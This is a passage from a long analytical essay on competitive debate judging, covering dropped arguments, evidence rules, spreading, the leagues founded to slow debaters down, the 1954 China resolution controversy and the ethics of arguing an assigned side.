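A hypothesis tester has more reason to hesitate. Goodnight and Mitchell recall that the literary critic Wayne Booth worried about whether he had to accept any "piece of silliness" that somebody believed and nobody could clearly refute. His answer was to imagine a capable opponent probing the claim. Nobody has probed the negative's argument here, so the lack of a rebuttal is no evidence for it. But the judge is testing the resolution, and the affirmative left an apparent refutation of it unanswered, so the negative probably wins on the benefit of the doubt.

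The vote of a judge acting as a policymaker depends on how likely the judge thinks an unanswered claim is to be true. Suppose the plan would help three million students, and the affirmative never answers the negative's claim that it would harm five million. If the judge treats that claim as certain, the negative wins. If the judge still thinks it is only 10% likely, the expected harm is to half a million students, and the affirmative wins.

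A strict stock-issues judge also votes affirmative, because the affirmative has shown a harm, a plan that reduces it and everything else on the traditional list, which does not include disadvantages. This result is partly luck, since the plan would have failed on solvency if the negative had falsely claimed that tutoring does not improve maths scores and the affirmative had left the claim unanswered.

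The critic of argument leans affirmative because the negative never explained why so many teachers would leave. If the negative had explained this carefully and cited a real economist who was wrong, the same judge might well have voted negative. None of these judges uses the falsity of the negative's claim as a reason to vote affirmative.

### Rules about evidence

The result changes if the negative made up the economist it cited. The American Forensics Association's *AFA Code of Standards* for college competition forbids fabricated and distorted evidence, and defines both regardless of who was responsible. A debater who reads a quotation that a teammate made up has therefore used fabricated evidence, even if they believed it was real. Distortion includes quoting out of context, leaving out important information and adding words without saying so. Officials check for distortion by comparing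 the evidence with the original source.

High-school debaters have similar duties under the National Speech & Debate Association's rules. They are responsible for the validity of all evidence they introduce, wherever they got it. They must say the author's surname and the year aloud, and let opponents see the relevant pages of the original. They may not add ellipses to shorten a quotation. They may skip words when reading aloud, but the text they give opponents must include those words.

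The association's *High School Event Rules Manual* (2022) defines "clipping" as claiming to have read a whole marked passage after leaving some of it out. It also lists as an offence quoting a view that an author described only to refute it, and presenting it as the author's own. The association's *Debate Evidence Rules* (2015) counts evidence as "non-existent" if the debater cannot produce the source or refuses to show it in time. Under the association's *District Tournament Operations Manual* (2014), officials could disqualify a debater for serious distortion or non-existent evidence, and in bad cases might inform the school.

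Unlike the flow, these rules allow the judge to look beyond the speeches. They are workable because the judge can settle a charge of misquotation by comparing two documents, whereas finding out whether tutoring programmes drain schools of teachers would take a research project.

Opponents usually have to notice the problem, though. One state league's *Guide to the New Evidence Standards for Judges*, which followed rule changes in 2016, distinguishes formal accusations from informal ones. A formal accusation stops the round, with no further speeches, while the judge evaluates an informal one like any other argument. A judge who applies the dropped-argument rule to an informal accusation could credit a false one because the innocent team forgot to deny it.

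Organisers are still adapting these rules. In July 2026, NCFCA, a Christian speech and debate league, added AI-generated information to the list of things that do not count as publicly available (*Summary of Rule and Ballot Changes for the 2026-2027 Season*, 2026).

Research partly makes up for the limits of the rules. Steiner and Panetta (2021) defend policy debate as repeated "fact interrogation", in which students learn to support arguments with evidence at a time when facts have less influence on public opinion. Because the resolution lasts all year, a team that loses to the claim about teachers in October can look it up and have an answer ready in November. This is an advantage over a format with 15 minutes' preparation, but it only improves later debates and doesn't change the October ballot.

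### Judges who announce their politics

When judges can choose their own paradigms, some choose political ones. Fishback quotes a judge, the 2019 national champion, who described herself as a Marxist-Leninist-Maoist "before anything else, including being a debate judge" and wrote that she would never vote for "rightest capitalist-imperialist positions". *Can you still have a debate in high school debate?*, a podcast episode from the free-speech organisation FIRE, gives other examples. One judge would listen to conservative-leaning arguments but warned debaters to "be careful". Another would consider accusations that an opponent had said or done something racist in their personal life.

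Fishback and Matthew Adelstein, another former debater, argued on the podcast that such judges were putting some positions off limits. The quotations show that the problem exists and reached the top level of debate, but not how common it was or how these judges actually voted.

Debaters can object that the draw may assign them to defend capitalism before a judge who has promised never to vote for it, so they have lost before anyone speaks. Tabula rasa judging rules this out because judges are supposed to set aside their own politics. But judges who let debaters propose any standard for deciding the round also let them propose political ones. Woods, writing two decades earlier, observed that judges had commonly explained their votes by saying they did not really believe the winning position. In some critique rounds, the debaters instead asked the judge to treat the ballot as a personal pledge.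 He called the result "ideological evangelism" and thought it left students less free to try out ideas they did not hold.

The best defence of the judges is that they were open about their politics. A judge with the same commitments whose paradigm didn't mention them would be more dangerous. Debaters who know a judge's politics can adapt, and some tournaments let each team "strike", or refuse, a number of judges. The American Forensics Association permits this if every team gets the same number.

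The National Speech & Debate Association's *Judge Paradigm Standards* (2025), updated that October, rule out statements like the champion's. Judges may not publish absolute statements about arguments or biases about the topic. A judge who dislikes fast speech should explain that it has been hard to follow in the past, not threaten to vote against it. Judges also may not offer to reward debaters who bring them snacks. The association wants judges to state how much experience they have, how they take notes, and whether they value argument over style, style over argument, or both equally. It monitors the paradigms on Tabroom and may edit or remove those that break the rules.

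These standards still let judges disagree about what wins a debate, even about how much style should count. They also regulate what judges write more directly than how they vote. The association tells judges to be impartial, but a judge could comply with the part that is easy to monitor by deleting a political pledge, then keep following it, and debaters would lose a useful warning.

### Asking the judge who was persuasive

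Some American leagues avoid most of this apparatus. Corbit reports that the International Public Debate Association uses lay judges instead of coaches and former debaters because it wants students to persuade an audience, not just gather evidence. The National Educational Debate Association also wants arguments that a general listener can follow, and prefers reasoning to evidence.

NCFCA's *Choosing a Winner* (2025) asks judges of its policy event to decide which team was "most persuasive to you". Judges decide as themselves and don't have to imagine an ideal voter or publish a paradigm. NCFCA also offers questions close to the stock issues: whether reform is needed, whether the plan would work, whether it is worth the cost and whether it is on topic. Debaters may persuade the judge to use another reasonable method.

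Judges should not credit arguments that nobody made or dismiss an argument only because they disagree with it, but they may apply "a filter of common sense". The claim about five million students without a maths teacher might not pass that filter, even if the affirmative forgot to answer it. A team that plainly deceives an opponent should not win.

A retired headteacher might reject the claim at once, while a judge who knew nothing about schools might find it alarming and vote for the negative. Policy judges who follow the flow would at least all treat the claim the same way. NCFCA accepts some inconsistency of this kind, warning that even experienced judges may disagree about a close round.

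## How have debaters responded when the rules for winning changed?

In early American college debates, judges voted much as they liked. Llano's *The counterfeit presentment* describes a 19th-century debate that Princeton lost to Harvard because the judges felt a patriotic duty to vote against the team praising the British system of government. In another early contest, the University of Chicago beat Columbia because the judges thought Columbia had presented more evidence than anyone could reasonably answer.

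Colleges found such results unfair and drafted the first formal rules for judges. Under these rules, the merits of the question "must not influence the decision", and judges had to assess logic, rebuttal, preparation and manner instead. American debaters have since competed under several standards for winning, and their history gives some evidence of how people respond to judging rules.

### Juryman or critic

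Speech teachers argued about judging in a new academic journal between 1915 and 1917. James O'Neill, its first editor, thought debating was a game and needed expert judges. As Llano (2021) recounts in *A Rhetorical Model of Debating*, O'Neill compared using anyone else to letting non-sculptors judge a sculpture contest. William Hawley Davis, a professor at Bowdoin College, thought the game taught students tricks for swaying judges. He wanted selected members of the audience to act as an open-minded assembly and vote on the motion itself.

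O'Neill (1920), in *A Manual of Debate and Oral Discussion*, distinguishes three ways of voting. One is to vote as a legislator would, on the question itself, using everything they know about it. O'Neill thought this absurd in a contest because debaters can't overturn a mature judge's opinions in a few minutes, so the organisers could just as well collect the votes by post weeks earlier.

A juryman votes only on the strength of the evidence presented in the debate. O'Neill objected that debaters rarely have time to prove a policy right by the standards of a court, so the negative would nearly always win. If judges instead just compared the evidence, the team that happened to draw the side with more of it would often win. A critic votes for the team that debated better overall, and O'Neill thought only this kind of vote was suitable for a contest.

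Hugh Neal Wells disagreed with O'Neill in "Judging Debates" (1917), published in the same issue of the journal as O'Neill's article on the juryman's vote. Wells argued that judges could not separate skill from the arguments, because an argument gets its force from skill. Richard Dean, a coach, summarises the dispute in Fisher's *Debates*, a symposium of Tennessee coaches from the 1970s.

The juryman and the critic can choose different winners, even though Wells was right that a judge can only observe skill through what debaters argue. Suppose one team reads out excellent evidence that anybody could have found but explains it badly, while its opponents argue skilfully from weak material. The juryman votes for the team with the excellent evidence, but the critic may well vote for its opponents.

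O'Neill predicted that if expert critics judged debates year after year, contestants would learn that only good debating could win, and that critics could penalise whatever was "cheap, tricky, superficial" until it disappeared. Tournaments did come to rely on expert judges, mostly debate coaches. But Dean reported that by the time of the symposium, most judges preferred to decide debates on the issues rather than on the debaters' skills.

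Jim Holm, another contributor, showed what this could lead to by describing a judge who called the affirmative "obviously the better debaters" and gave them eight more speaker points, which are marks for individual performance. The judge still voted negative because the negative had raised more attacks than the affirmative had time to answer. Decades earlier, Columbia had lost a debate because it presented too much for its opponents to answer.

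### Why speed paid

Debaters use the term "spreading" for making more arguments than the opponents have time to answer. It works because many policy judges treat an unanswered argument as true. Suppose a claim takes 10 seconds to make and 30 seconds to refute, and each team has nine minutes. The attacking team can make 54 claims, but its opponents can refute only 18. Two-thirds of the claims would still go unanswered if both teams had longer speeches of equal length.

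Now suppose either team can double its speaking speed. The table shows how many claims go unanswered.

| | Reply at normal speed | Reply at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at normal speed | 36 of 54 | 18 of 54 |
| Attack at double speed | 90 of 108 | 72 of 108 |

Each team gains by speeding up, whatever the other does. If both speed up, the proportion of unanswered claims stays the same, but the judge has 72 of them to deal with instead of 36.

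Real debaters can answer several similar claims at once and ignore trivial ones, though any claim they ignore may decide the round. Judges could remove most of the advantage of making many claims by crediting only those supported by reasons. If giving reasons added 20 seconds to each claim, a claim would take 30 seconds, and the attacking team could make only 18, which its opponents would have time to refute.

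The dropped-argument rule also rewards claims about enormous harms. *Why Do Debaters Speak So Fast* (2020), a post on the debate website The 3NR, reprints a passage from *The Topeka School*, a 2019 novel by the former debater Ben Lerner. In it, a fictional student reading at 340 words a minute argues that a plan will overburden the family courts, which will lead to civil collapse and then nuclear war. The narrator observes that almost every plan, however minor, would lead to nuclear holocaust.

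Suppose the affirmative's plan would save 1,000 lives. The negative replies that it would overload the courts, that the overload would cause civil collapse, that a foreign power would then attack, and that the attack would start a war killing a billion people. If the affirmative doesn't respond, a judge who accepts every unanswered argument weighs a billion deaths against 1,000 lives. A more sceptical judge might give each of the four steps only a 10% chance. The whole chain then has a 1 in 10,000 chance, but the expected loss is still 100,000 lives, so the negative wins. The affirmative would win only if the judge thought the chain less likely than one in a million.

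The affirmative can point out how weak each step is, but it may do better by arguing that its plan would prevent a catastrophe, such as a war. Both teams then have a reason to argue about nuclear war in a debate about family courts. A judge could give such long chains of guesses no weight, but tabula rasa judges try not to intervene in this way.

Southworth's *The 1990s and the Evolution of Debate* reports that debaters in final rounds of the National Debate Tournament (NDT) spoke at just over 200 words a minute in 1949 and at 318 in 1990. It also reports that the two teams in the 1969 final read 62 quotations between them, which seemed a lot at the time, and that the teams in the 1984 final read 192.

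By 1990, finalists were reading seven times as many quotations as in 1949 but speaking only about one and a half times as fast. If total speaking time stayed about the same, they spoke less than a quarter as many words per quotation. Debaters were therefore offering more support and spending less time on each piece, as one would expect from the arithmetic. They may also have been responding to criticism from coaches. Southworth notes that in 1948 three leading coaches each named inadequate research or unsupported claims as debaters' worst fault.

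### Leagues founded to slow debaters down

Several groups of coaches tried to escape these habits by starting new leagues. The Cross Examination Debate Association began as a south-western league in September 1971 and took its present name in May 1974, according to its constitution (CEDA, 2022). Simerly writes in *"Speak a new world!"* that the association stressed a balance between analysis, evidence and delivery from the start.

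Jim Brooks, who coached teams in both CEDA and NDT debate, thought CEDA's founders had reacted almost solely against fast delivery, as he wrote in a 1983 conference paper, *Intercollegiate Forensics in the 1980s*. General audiences could at least understand the speeches, and having two resolutions a year let new students join after Christmas without being months behind on research. But Brooks found most of the debating mediocre, and complained that "talk slower and use humor" was not a theory of argument. Some CEDA judges rejected arguments merely for being "NDT" arguments, which left debaters unsure what they had done wrong.

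Meanwhile, NDT debaters had started speaking much faster. CEDA may have contributed by attracting the coaches who most disliked speed, which left fewer of them to vote against it in NDT debates. Although CEDA originally broke away from policy debate, it now describes itself as the main national association promoting college policy debate, and it helps choose the annual policy topic along with the NDT's committee.

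High school debate followed a similar pattern. Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one format usually about values, started around 1980 as a slower alternative to policy debate. Public Forum followed in 2002 as a stronger reaction against speed. By 2020, according to The 3NR, Lincoln-Douglas was often as fast as policy debate, and so were many Public Forum rounds.

The National Educational Debate Association (NEDA) changed who did the judging. A coach at Ferris State University in Michigan co-founded the association in 1994 (American Forensic Association, 2023). Its mission statement calls for debate to be "a practical educational experience" (quoted in Underberg, *The National Educational Debate Association*). NEDA's *Lay Judge Hints* says tournaments were rewarding jargon, aggression, rapid delivery and strategic manipulation, all of which would be liabilities in the real world.

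NEDA therefore invites judges from outside debating and asks them to respond genuinely, not as they imagine a coach would. They should vote against a team that is rude or too fast to understand, even if it is ahead on the issues. This is close to O'Neill's critic's vote, except that O'Neill wanted experts to cast it. NEDA's *Objectives and Procedures* asks tournament hosts to try to give lay judges half of all ballots, so coaches and other experienced judges can still decide many rounds. NEDA has kept its commitment to lay judges, while CEDA returned to policy debate.

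In the Reagan Foundation's high-school contest, heavy use of debate jargon can lose a debater points, and judges ask questions during the round, such as "Why should I care about this issue?" A debater who has rushed through an argument may then have to explain it to the judge.

### Public Forum in 2026

Bryce Piotrowski, the coach who asked how short a claim about data centres and extinction could become before judges rejected it, thinks Public Forum judges are now causing the problem the format was meant to solve. Writing for the National Debate Coaches Association, he transcribes part of a case he heard at the 2026 Tournament of Champions, a leading national contest. The team's reason for claiming that Congress would reject a withdrawal from NATO was that one Republican senator had defended the alliance. In arguing that Russia would start a catastrophic war, the team read the fragment "Increased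 artillery 17-fold".

Piotrowski objects that judges credit these fragmentary claims as they stand. He does not say the claims are false, and he thinks a team could develop them into good arguments. A team that spends time pointing out the gaps may hear from the judge that there is still "a risk" the argument is true. Some judges barely listen to the first speeches because they are reading the debaters' documents, so speaking unclearly does not hurt a debater.

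His threshold is that a judge must be able to explain an argument without adding any reasoning, and he also applies it to timing. If a team supplies a missing reason only near the end of the round, the judge should treat it as a new argument that came too late. Otherwise, a team could make dozens of incomplete arguments, see which ones its opponents ignored, and finish only those.

This would make it much less useful to make many quick claims. It would do less to discourage catastrophe scenarios, because a team can give a reason for each step in a very unlikely chain of events. Judges would also disagree about when a claim was complete, and a debater who thought one sentence was enough might lose because the judge wanted three.

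Piotrowski describes improvement as well as decline. He writes that Public Forum debaters are more technically proficient than any earlier generation, and that the quality of their evidence has broadly improved. He credits judges' ballots for these improvements too, and says that "ballots alone reward behavior". That claim is too strong as a description of what drives debaters.

### Other explanations

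People complained that debaters talked too fast long before policy judges adopted their modern paradigms. The 3NR (2020) traces the complaint back to a 1918 article by Charles Lindsley, a professor at the University of Minnesota. Time limits give speakers a reason to hurry, but they can't alone explain why debaters became so much faster in the four decades after 1949, because debates already had time limits then.

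Changes in how judges worked may explain more. Southworth recalls that in 1969 judges never read the debaters' evidence after a round, but by 1975 virtually all of them did. Once judges could read the evidence afterward, debaters had less need to be understood as they spoke. Computer databases later made it easier to find quotations. Southworth admits that the causes of the growing emphasis on evidence are hard to separate.

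Former debaters also came to do much of the judging, and debaters gained more say over who judged them. In 1983 Brooks complained that debaters would rather be judged by a first-year graduate student who had just stopped competing than by someone who had written a leading argumentation textbook. At many tournaments, teams now rank the available judges, and organisers try to assign judges whom both teams rank highly. If most teams prefer judges who can follow fast speech, judges who can't will hear fewer important rounds, even if nobody changes their mind about speed. The National Debate Tournament's *NDT Book 2020* (2020) reports significant opposition to this system from people who think it excludes some perspectives.

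Some judges disliked fast speaking but never let that affect their ballots, so debaters could not learn from their disapproval. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Modde writes of being ashamed, as a judge, of having helped perpetuate the problem by not making debaters speak clearly.

Specialised coaching probably spread the successful techniques. Education Week (1994) described two debate partners from Iowa who went to separate summer camps to meet more judges and gather more evidence. Public Forum has such camps too, and Piotrowski helps to run one. Coaches and former debaters who work in several formats can soon bring into a new league the habits it was founded to avoid.

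These explanations are partly compatible with the one based on judging rules, because coaches teach what wins and former debaters tend to vote for what they learned. But they suggest that rewriting the rules will achieve little if the same people keep judging. NEDA did change the judges, but slow speeches at its tournaments would not show that lay judges had caused them. The tournaments are open only to members, who presumably joined because they already disliked fast debating.

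All of this evidence is observational, and the leagues differed in their topics, students and coaches as well as their judging rules. Southworth's figures cover only final rounds, where the teams are unusually good, and much of the other evidence is testimony from coaches who disliked what they saw. CEDA, Lincoln-Douglas and Public Forum all moved towards faster debating, but they shared too many people to count as three independent trials.

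Better evidence comes from debaters who slow down when a judge asks for this in their paradigm. The debaters have the same talent and training as in the previous round, so the judge's preference probably explains the change. This shows that debaters adapt to individual judges, but it doesn't show that a rule reshaped a whole format over decades. A tournament could test part of the larger claim by telling a randomly chosen half of its judges to ignore claims without reasons, announcing this to the teams before each round, and counting how many claims the teams made.

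## Is it wrong to argue for a side one does not believe?

New leagues and new judges do not satisfy critics who object to assigned sides. Theodore Roosevelt made that objection in his 1913 autobiography, where he wrote that he never practised debating as a student. He was sorry to have missed the training in public speaking but "exceedingly glad" to have avoided contests in which students defended a side whether or not they believed in it.

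Roosevelt thought debaters come to feel that "their convictions have nothing to do with their arguments". He also wanted colleges to turn out young men with ardent convictions "on the side of the right". These are separate concerns, since a student can be sincere and wrong. Teaching the right convictions requires somebody at the college to know which side is right, and Roosevelt's own examples included colonial policy and the need for a navy, on which Americans of his day disagreed. The complaint about sincerity doesn't depend on knowing that. It also differs from the charge that debating spoils people's reasoning, because a debater could reason well for a side they reject.

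Roosevelt made an exception for lawyers, saying only that the legal system requires them to argue for sides they may not believe. The usual justification is that an accused person needs an advocate and that courts decide better after hearing both sides. Nobody in a debate about the navy has a comparable right to a defence. But once Roosevelt allowed the exception, he could no longer object to all insincere argument, and defenders of debating only had to show that debating also served a good enough purpose.

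*Debating Conviction*, by the communication scholars Greene and Hicks, recounts that O'Neill, the speech teacher who wanted expert judges, called debating an "intellectual sport" in 1915. Nobody expects chess players to believe in the side they play, but the comparison is less comfortable when the speeches are about current foreign policy.

### The China resolution of 1954

The 1954 national college debate resolution was that the United States should extend diplomatic recognition to the communist government that had ruled mainland China since 1949. The United States did not recognise that government, and American and Chinese troops had recently fought each other in Korea. The topic had easily led a poll of colleges. Under the usual tournament rules, each team would argue for recognition in about half its debates.

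Four state teachers' colleges in Nebraska refused to take part. Herbert Cushing, president of the one at Kearney, objected to having debaters "spend half their time to argue the Communist side". He said someone was trying to indoctrinate a few thousand students with a dangerous philosophy, according to a New York Times report transcribed in the blog post *Commies Take Over Debate!!* (2006). West Point, Annapolis and the Merchant Marine Academy also banned the topic, Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The College* (1954) reported.

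The Army's reason was that cadets should not debate so controversial a subject when national policy was already settled. West Point offered to debate farm subsidies instead, but the Times pointed out that these were also controversial and that the country had had a policy on them for more than two decades. The Navy said that arguing the affirmative would mean upholding the communist party line, expose midshipmen to misrepresentation and give the communists a propaganda device. Wake Forest's student newspaper, Old Gold & Black, collected these statements in *‘See It Now’ May Picture Winstead* (1954) and an accompanying article.

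Roanoke College in Virginia reportedly refused only the affirmative side. Its coach thought, with some reason, that arguing it was dangerous for his students. A debater at Duke had asked a Virginia congressman, Edward Robeson, for material on the topic. Robeson replied that quotations from an affirmative speech "may embarrass you for the rest of your life", and asked which member of the faculty was responsible for the team.

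Debate organisations stood by the topic. Greene and Hicks report that Karl Wallace, president of the Speech Association of America, and the national debate committee refused to change it. The president of Tau Kappa Alpha, an honour society for debaters, condemned the attempts to suppress it. Princeton's debaters sent telegrams to the Secretary of State, the governor of Nebraska and the colleges concerned, comparing the bans to the methods of the Kremlin. When Annapolis offered to debate Dartmouth on another topic, the Dartmouth students declined because accepting would tacitly approve the ban. They suggested that Annapolis instead debate whether the academies should be allowed to debate the China topic.

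Most of this was a defence of free speech, which is a good answer to a government that forbids students to argue for recognition, but a poor one to someone who thinks students should argue for it only if they favour it. A student who opposed recognition could appeal to the same freedom in refusing to argue for it, but the tournament rules did not allow that refusal.

Nathan Pusey, Harvard's president, said in The Harvard Crimson's *Pusey Assails Ban on Red China* (1954) that nobody assumes a student believes what they argue in a debate. That November, Edward R. Murrow's television programme *See It Now* showed two Princeton students winning a debate for the affirmative and then explaining that they personally opposed recognition of Communist China.

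The season continued despite the bans. President Eisenhower, a West Point graduate, said he would have let the academies take part. In April 1955, West Point hosted the National Debate Tournament, where teams from other colleges debated the recognition of China. Thomas Waddell, who had explained Dartmouth's position on Murrow's programme, finished fifth in the speaker rankings.

### Murphy's argument

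Richard Murphy, a professor of speech, discussed sincerity in "The Ethics of Debating Both Sides" (1957). By then Senator Joseph McCarthy had lost his influence, and Murphy could object to debating both sides without appearing to agree with the people who had tried to ban the topic.

Murphy regarded debating as a form of public speaking, and held that a "public statement is a public commitment". In his view, people who address an audience about public policy vouch for what they say, so they should study and discuss the question until they know where they stand, and only then speak for that position. A debater who supports recognition at ten o'clock and opposes it at noon has vouched for two incompatible policies. At least one of the speeches was therefore insincere, and both were if the debater was undecided.

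Voters would think badly of a politician who argued for or against a treaty with equal force, depending on which side they drew. Murphy saw no reason to hold students to a lower standard. He also worried that if the public came to suspect that advocates never mean what they say, people would have less reason to listen to the arguments.

He objected to the rule that students must argue both sides to compete. Some tournaments avoided it by letting a college enter four debaters, two of whom always argued the affirmative and two the negative. Greene and Hicks note a drawback for organisers, who needed equal numbers of affirmative and negative teams.

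A more serious difficulty is that some positions would have too few sincere defenders. Suppose 90 of 100 debaters oppose recognising China. If everyone speaks only from conviction, the ten who favour it must take the affirmative in every debate, and most of the others will have nobody to debate. The students with the popular view would also get the least practice in hearing it challenged. Murphy could accept this for the sake of honesty, or organisers could choose topics on which students were more evenly divided. British Parliamentary debate could hardly exist if debaters had to believe their side, because they have too little time to form a conviction before they speak.

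### The replies

Nicholas Cripe answered Murphy later in 1957. George Dell followed in 1958 with "In Defense of Debating Both Sides", as did Douglas Ehninger with "The Debate about Debating". Defenders of debating both sides denied that a tournament speech was a public statement in Murphy's sense. They compared the tournament to a laboratory, where students could try out arguments safely. On this view, the judge knows that a debater who argues for recognising China is asking for a win.

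This seems right about what a debater asserts. An actor who says on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark isn't lying, because he isn't telling the audience anything about himself. But while everyone in the room knows that the debater's side was assigned by draw, nobody has agreed to disregard the debater's facts. Policy debate punishes fabricated quotations because judges and opponents rely on quotations being real. A debater can therefore defend a position they reject without deceiving anyone, but they are still lying if they invent a turnout figure.

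The other reply was that arguing both sides tests a person's convictions. Cripe thought it made citizens more ethical by deepening their understanding of the opposing arguments. *Talking At Cross Purposes* (2006) recounts that Star Muir made a similar case in 1993, calling research and debate on both sides essential to a "reasoned moral identity". Ehninger regarded debate as a way of investigating a question, in which advocates on each side make the best case they can and someone else decides. In such a debate, the advocates contribute arguments rather than testimony, so the judge doesn't need to know their private opinions.

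Murphy also wanted students to examine both sides, but before they spoke in public. The real disagreement is over whether debaters need convictions before they argue or can form sound ones by debating, a question that A. Craig Baird, a debate coach and scholar, had raised in 1955. Murphy could say that students might test their beliefs by writing out both cases in private, without saying anything insincere to anyone. The best response is probably that few people build a strong case against their own view unless something depends on it, and that a student who has to face an able opponent will look harder for the strongest argument. That is plausible, but it is a claim about psychology, and nobody can establish it by defining what a debate speech is.

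### What if the audience does not know?

The laboratory reply depends heavily on the audience knowing how debaters get their sides. In an ordinary preliminary round, the only listeners may be a judge, the opponents and perhaps a coach, and they all know this.

By contrast, a viewer of Murrow's who watched the two Princeton students argue for recognition and then switched off would reasonably have thought that they favoured it. The students dealt with this by explaining themselves afterwards. A chairperson could give that explanation in one sentence at the start of any public debate, and a debater who then argued for recognition would deceive nobody who had been listening.

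People who were not in the room are harder to deal with. Robeson's warning to the Duke student was a threat, but he was right that a quotation can be repeated without its context. An opponent in an election 20 years later could print the student's best sentence in favour of recognition and leave out that the student had argued the opposite the same afternoon. The Navy's fear of misrepresentation was reasonable for the same reason, but its claim that the affirmative amounted to the party line was not. The Times pointed out that Churchill's government recognised communist China, and nobody supposed that Churchill was a communist.

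When someone quotes a debater out of context, the person who removed the context is mainly to blame. The debater took the risk of being misquoted, which is a reason for tournaments to let students decline that risk, but taking it is not deception. The risk is greater today because tournaments film some rounds and put them online.

Telling the audience that sides are assigned by draw addresses only the objection that debaters deceive their listeners. Roosevelt objected to what the practice does to the speaker, and that objection would apply even if every listener understood the rules.

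### From permission to duty

Cripe, Dell and Ehninger defended a practice that Murphy thought wrong. Dennis Day went further in "The Ethics of Democratic Debate" (1966), arguing that debaters should sometimes speak against their own convictions. Day thought the main danger to democracy came from fanatics, who had too much conviction, and that students who learned to argue other people's positions would be less likely to become fanatics. A democracy also needs to hear unpopular views at full strength, so when nobody present holds such a view, somebody must argue for it anyway.

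Greene and Hicks call this a transfer of conviction. Day's student becomes less attached to a position on China and more attached to debate as the proper way for a democracy to choose one. Because the student still has a sincere commitment, this is an ingenious answer to Roosevelt, who had assumed that a person who argues for either side must care about neither.

The speaker's commitment to debate works less well as an answer to Murphy. A person can believe deeply in fair trials and still commit perjury. If giving a debate speech did mean vouching for the policy it supported, the speaker's love of debate would not make an insincere speech honest. Day must still either rely on the earlier reply that the audience takes the speech as an exercise or show that hearing every view matters more than sincerity.

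### "Lost Convictions"

In *Lost Convictions* (2005), a critical reading of this history, Ronald Greene and Darrin Hicks argued that debating both sides separated speech from conviction to teach students to value debate as a democratic method. They connected this to the Cold War, when Americans pointed to free speech as proof that their country differed from the Soviet Union. In their account, a student who could argue either side showed that American citizens were open-minded, which helped support the idea that the United States was exceptional.

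Part of the argument was about social class. Greene and Hicks compared debaters with art critics, who learn to set aside their immediate pleasure in a work and take pleasure in assessing it. Schools and families teach this detachment to some people more than others, and professionals use it to claim authority for their judgements. A policy analyst, for example, may say that a recommendation deserves trust because it doesn't depend on the analyst's feelings. Greene and Hicks thought that switching sides trained students in the same detachment.

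They held that arguing for a side one does not believe is not a neutral technique, because it teaches a particular, liberal view of citizenship and makes other views of what debate is for harder to take seriously. They did not conclude that students should argue only for what they believe, and they say so explicitly in their later chapter.

Greene and Hicks's history usefully corrects defenders who present switching sides as simply a way to think better, but it is less convincing as an objection to the practice. A practice can serve Cold War propaganda and still be good for students, and a resemblance between debaters and professional analysts doesn't show that debating produces the analysts' attitudes. Some critics will also find the liberal commitment to hearing both sides that Greene and Hicks identify acceptable.

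Debaters soon started reading the article in rounds as evidence against switching sides. *Defending Switch-Sides Contest Debating*, a post on The 3NR, collected three passages that their opponents could read in reply. A student could use prepared quotations to argue in one round that separating speech from conviction is harmful and in the next that it is valuable.

In a 2007 reply, Eric English and five colleagues defended the practice, arguing that debating both sides breaks down the habit of dividing the world into "us" and "them". They suggested that the decision to keep the China topic may even have helped restrain McCarthyism. Greene and Hicks called this a heroic story and objected that it treats strong conviction as fundamentalism. The objection is fair, since a person can be certain that torture is wrong without being a fanatic. English and colleagues would have a stronger case if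 they claimed only that arguing for the other side makes that side harder to caricature.

Mitchell (2010), in *Switch-side debating meets demand-driven rhetoric of science*, points to American government agencies that use structured debates in intelligence assessment and policy planning. Nobody accuses an analyst of lying for arguing against the agency's conclusion, because everyone at the meeting knows the analyst was assigned that side. Steiner and Panetta make the broader claim that teaching students to switch sides is essential to protecting democratic principles, which is a strong claim about an activity in which few citizens take part.

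### Positions a debater may refuse

*The Project and Switch Side Debate*, a University of Georgia blog post written around the time of a season on nuclear weapons, responds to critics who had asked whether a debater would have to argue that slavery was good. It says debaters should be willing to examine and even advocate that argument within a round, because doing so does not mean adopting the belief and may help them defeat it. It concedes that someone might refuse as a matter of conscience, but says this does not excuse refusing to argue both sides of nuclear disarmament.

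The concession is sensible, but it shows that the laboratory reply omits at least one thing, the effect on listeners. If all that mattered was that a debate speech committed the speaker to nothing, there would be no more reason to object in conscience to defending slavery than to defending disarmament. A Black debater who has to sit through a polished defence of slavery may find it degrading even while knowing that the speaker doesn't believe it.

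Some Black scholars and coaches have extended this objection to ordinary topics. Lawrence Grandpre, as summarised by Greene and Hicks, objects that debaters cite Black suffering for or against a plan whenever it helps them win. White students can use the work of Black radical writers to argue against the Black students those writers hoped to empower. Shanara Rose Reid-Brinkley argues that to succeed in competition, students of colour must perform according to the norms of a mostly white activity. For these students, detachment from the topic may mean detachment from their own history, which was rarely the case for students debating China in 1954.

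Some teams have responded by declining to affirm the resolution and arguing about debate itself, often from personal experience. Critics reply that opponents cannot fairly attack an argument when doing so seems to mean attacking the person making it. Athanasopoulos and Sugino (2023) argue in *Clash of the Uncivilized* that rounds can produce real engagement and disagreement even when both teams abandon the traditional approach. If so, debaters may not need assigned sides on a policy to test each other's views. Such rounds would not guarantee sincerity either, because the teams would still be competing for a ballot.

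### Premises still in dispute

The dispute is about whether a speech on public policy commits the speaker to its position even when every listener knows that sides were assigned by draw. Murphy thought it did, and his critics disagree. Hardly anyone on either side thinks that deceiving an audience is acceptable, or that debaters deceive an experienced tournament judge about their beliefs. The critics seem to have the better argument about debates held in private, but a weaker case about broadcasts and recordings that do not explain the format.

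Roosevelt and Day also disagreed about how debate affects debaters: Roosevelt expected it to make them indifferent to the truth of what they said, and Day expected it to make them tolerant. Researchers can study this, and have measured how people's beliefs shift after they defend an assigned side. Such measurements cannot settle whether citizens ought to care more about a fair hearing than about the causes being heard, or which positions a student may refuse to defend without giving up the right to compete.

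## Does rewarding persuasion teach sophistry?

A debater who deceives nobody may still learn to reason badly. Critics have said for more than two thousand years that rewarding persuasion teaches sophistry, argument meant to convince whether or not it is sound. The word comes from the sophists, teachers who travelled between Greek cities in the fifth century BC and charged for lessons, often in public speaking.

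### Protagoras and the weaker argument

Protagoras was the most famous of the sophists. Diogenes Laertius, who wrote his biography more than six centuries later, credits him with holding the first debating contests and with saying that there are two opposing arguments on every question. His critics said he taught students to make the weaker argument the stronger.

Aristotle explains the phrase in the *Rhetoric* with a trick from an older teacher's handbook. A weak man on trial for assault argues that somebody like him is unlikely to have attacked anyone, which is a fair point. A strong man on the same charge argues that he is unlikely to have done it either, because he would have known that everyone would suspect him. Aristotle thought people were right to be angry at Protagoras for promising to teach such arguments, because the strong man's argument only seems probable.

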